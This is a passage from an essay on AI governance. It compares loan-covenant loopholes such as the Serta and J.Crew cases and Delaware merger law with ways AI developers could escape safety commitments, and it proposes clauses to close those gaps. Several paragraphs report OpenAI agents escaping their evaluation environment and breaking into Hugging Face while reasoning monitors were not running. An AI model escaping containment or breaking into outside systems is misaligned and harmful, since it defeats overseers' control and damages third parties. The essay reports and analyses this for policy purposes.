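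The mattress maker Serta Simmons had a dispute with its lenders over the phrase "open market purchases" in its loan agreement. The agreement required Serta to share repayments among lenders in proportion to what each had lent, and changing that rule needed the consent of every lender affected. As an exception, Serta could buy back loans from individual lenders through open market purchases.

In June 2020 Serta made a private deal with lenders who held a majority of the loans. They lent the company $200 million more and swapped about $1.2 billion of their old loans for $875 million of new ones. Serta would repay all this new debt first. The majority amended the agreement to allow the debt, and Serta called the swap an open market purchase. The agreement still gave the other lenders a right to equal sharing, but their loans now ranked behind more than $1 billion of new debt.

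A bankruptcy judge accepted Serta's reading in 2023. On 31 December 2024 a federal appeals court rejected it, holding that an open market purchase must take place on the market where such loans normally trade. The excluded Serta lenders had waited four and a half years for that ruling. On the same day, a New York appeals court allowed a similar deal by the telecoms company Mitel, whose agreement let it "purchase" loans without mentioning an open market.

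### The activity moves out of reach

The clothing retailer J.Crew avoided its lenders' restrictions by moving an asset. It owed about $1.5 billion on a loan secured by its property, including its brand. The restrictions applied to most of its subsidiaries but not those classed as "unrestricted".

In December 2016 J.Crew used two allowances in the loan agreement to move $250 million worth of its trademarks to a Cayman Islands subsidiary that was restricted but had not guaranteed the loan. Another clause let such a subsidiary pass on what it had received this way to an unrestricted one. J.Crew argued that the agreement permitted each step. The trademarks ended up outside the lenders' security, and in 2017 the company used them to back new notes, which it exchanged for its parent company's debt.

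An AI developer could similarly move a model to a subsidiary or partner that has made no promise. More simply, it could keep the model for its own research. If a commitment applies only when the company releases a model, the company can run a dangerous model internally for months without breaking the commitment.

OpenAI's two frameworks treat internal models differently. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards during the development of a model with Critical capabilities, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, mainly covers released models. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from circumventing oversight.

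Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and points out that OpenAI left out the promise to stop further development when a model reaches Critical capability. The Preparedness Framework also provides for outside evaluations, whereas under the newer document OpenAI "may" ask experts for input. OpenAI has named the newer document as its official framework under California law, so California would have a much weaker case if OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the older one.

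OpenAI (2026) answers that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Using two documents this way is reasonable, because a company that risks a penalty for each broken promise will make fewer ambitious promises in a legal document, and might drop them altogether if it had no other document to put them in. But outsiders then have to check which document contains a promise before they know whether anyone can enforce it.

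The July break-in at Hugging Face began in an evaluation inside OpenAI, which shows why commitments need to cover internal use. The newer framework may apply to that evaluation because the agents escaped their test environment. But OpenAI does not define which internal cases count, so it would be the first to decide whether this one does.

### The company changes around the promise

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024, when Musk was already suing OpenAI over its turn towards profit. The company had not announced the change.

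xAI then bought the social network X in March 2025 for $33 billion in stock, and Musk said the two companies' futures were "intertwined", according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX, his rocket company, later agreed to acquire xAI's parent in its *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), dated 31 January. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) explains that Nevada filings suggest a temporary SpaceX subsidiary merged into that parent, leaving the parent as the surviving company.

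A company that survives a merger of this kind normally keeps its contracts, but the buyer does not become a party to them. If xAI had given an outsider a safety covenant, SpaceX could have developed models in another subsidiary not bound by it. There is no sign that Musk arranged the mergers for this purpose, and xAI had few binding safety promises to escape.

Under Delaware law, a merger can remove a promise in a company's charter that an amendment could not. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Keller v. Wilson* (1936) that a company could not amend its charter to cancel dividends it already owed to preferred stockholders. In *Federal United v. Havender* (1940), the same court let a company cancel such dividends by merging with its own subsidiary. Delaware judges treat each part of the corporation statute as independent, so a company that follows the rules for mergers does not also have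 to satisfy the rules for amendments, even if the result is the same.

Suppose a developer's charter forbids releases without safeguard X, and the holder of one special share can veto any amendment that would harm that share's rights. The founders control 50.1 percent of the votes and want to remove the safeguard requirement.

| Step | Amending the charter | Merging into an empty subsidiary |
| --- | --- | --- |
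| Board approves | Required | Required |
| Majority of the stock approves | Required | Required |
| Holder of the special share approves | Required | Not required, unless the charter covers mergers |
| What happens to the rule | It stays if the holder refuses | It disappears if the subsidiary's charter leaves it out |

The holder could still sue the directors for disloyalty, but it would have lost its veto.

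A few words in a charter can prevent this. Avatex, a Delaware company that owed its preferred stockholders years of dividends, planned to merge into a subsidiary called Xetava and convert their shares into common stock. Its charter required holders of two thirds of one series of preferred stock to approve any harmful change to that series' rights, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held that these words gave those holders a vote on the merger. In a 1989 case, a lower court had found no such right in a similar clause without those words.

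Even professional investors sometimes leave mergers out of these clauses. In 2002, four years after *Avatex*, the venture capital firm Benchmark tried to block a merger that would weaken its preferred stock in a financial company. It lost because its clause covered changes to its rights but did not mention mergers.

A company can also convert itself into a corporation of another state. Since 2022, a Delaware company has generally needed approval from only a majority of its stock to do this, rather than all of it. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the deferential business judgment rule to TripAdvisor's planned move to Nevada, where directors are harder to sue. A drafter should therefore name conversions as well as mergers, rather than rely on "or otherwise" to cover them.

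### Nobody checks

Google promises new safety evaluations when an update gives a model "meaningful new capabilities" or much better performance. In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher's organisation asked whether Google had published new evaluations. A Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that further evaluations had confirmed Deep Think was safe.

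A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. She may be right, but Deep Think also gives a model more time to reason, which can raise scores by itself, and outsiders could not tell which explanation was correct.

xAI left an even simpler question open. It did not report whether Grok Code Fast 1 met the one-in-20 limit on restricted questions, and its framework committed it only to say that it "may" publish such results.

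A safeguard can also fail without anyone deciding to drop it. OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring its internal agents. Not For Private Gain notes that, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI acknowledged that its software for monitoring its models' reasoning had not run on the evaluations involved.

### Wording that closes the gaps

Lenders responded to J.Crew and Serta with new clauses. A "J.Crew blocker" stops a borrower from moving important intellectual property to an unrestricted subsidiary. A "Serta blocker" requires the consent of each affected lender before other debt can rank ahead of theirs. Lenders cannot always get these clauses, because a borrower with plenty of loan offers can refuse them.

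The same approach suggests five additions to a safety commitment.

| Addition | What it would provide | Where it could have helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose clause | If the wording is unclear, it has the meaning that best keeps dangerous models behind safeguards | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Wider coverage | The promise applies to affiliates, successors, partners and internal use | OpenAI's internal evaluations |
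| Outside interpreter | A named outsider settles disputes, and the stricter reading applies until then | Grok Code Fast 1, GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Anti-merger wording | Nobody can remove the promise by amendment, merger, conversion, transfer of assets or otherwise without the enforcer's consent | A takeover like xAI's, if there had been a promise to protect |
| Full reporting | Before each release, the company publishes its result for every limit | xAI's unreported limit, Deep Think |

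A purpose clause does little by itself, because judges tend to follow a specific permission over a general aim when experts have drafted the contract. J.Crew relied on such permissions. The clause should state that it overrides the exceptions.

The outside interpreter is probably the most useful addition, because most of the AI disputes are about what words mean. The covenant described earlier gives an expert 14 days to decide whether a change weakens the commitment, and the same expert could interpret the existing text. xAI would then have had to argue before the release that MASK was the wrong test for a coding model. The expert could have allowed a release limited to coding, or asked for a test of whether the model lies about its work. A two-week wait would have disrupted xAI far less than an unexpected pause of several months.

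OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general already blocks several corporate workarounds. According to Not For Private Gain's summary, the Foundation's approval rights cover mergers, the creation of more Class N shares and any new stock that votes on directors. Without the last two rights, the company could leave the Foundation's shares untouched and outvote them with new ones. The Safety and Security Committee also oversees the company's "controlled affiliates".

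However, wording of this kind would not cover business partners, because they are not controlled affiliates. It would not have applied when Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's clearance. To bind partners, a developer would need to put the same safeguards into its licences. Not For Private Gain also wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive a stock-market listing, which OpenAI expects in 2027 or sooner.

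### What tighter wording costs

Each new clause can leave a new gap. In 2024 the software company Pluralsight moved intellectual property to a restricted subsidiary that had not guaranteed the company's loans. A standard J.Crew blocker covers only unrestricted subsidiaries, so it would not have prevented the move. A long list of forbidden routes also makes it easier to argue that the drafters meant to allow whatever they left out.

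Wider coverage can also block work that makes models safer. xAI removes safeguards when it tests for dangerous abilities, which is standard practice because refusals would hide what the model can do. A flat ban on internal use without safeguards would forbid these tests. A drafter would therefore exempt evaluations, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The exemption would therefore need its own conditions, such as an isolated network and working monitors, and those could also become too strict or out of date.

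Anti-merger wording has a similar drawback. A developer running out of money might find a buyer with better security and more safety staff. An enforcer with a veto could block the sale, or delay it until the buyer gave up. The enforcer should therefore be required to approve any buyer that accepts the same commitments and can show it is able to keep them.

A drafter can avoid some of this by writing a short rule and relying on the interpreter to apply it to new situations. The text then needs fewer exceptions and goes out of date more slowly. But the developer has to accept unpredictable rulings from someone it does not control, so it may refuse to sign.
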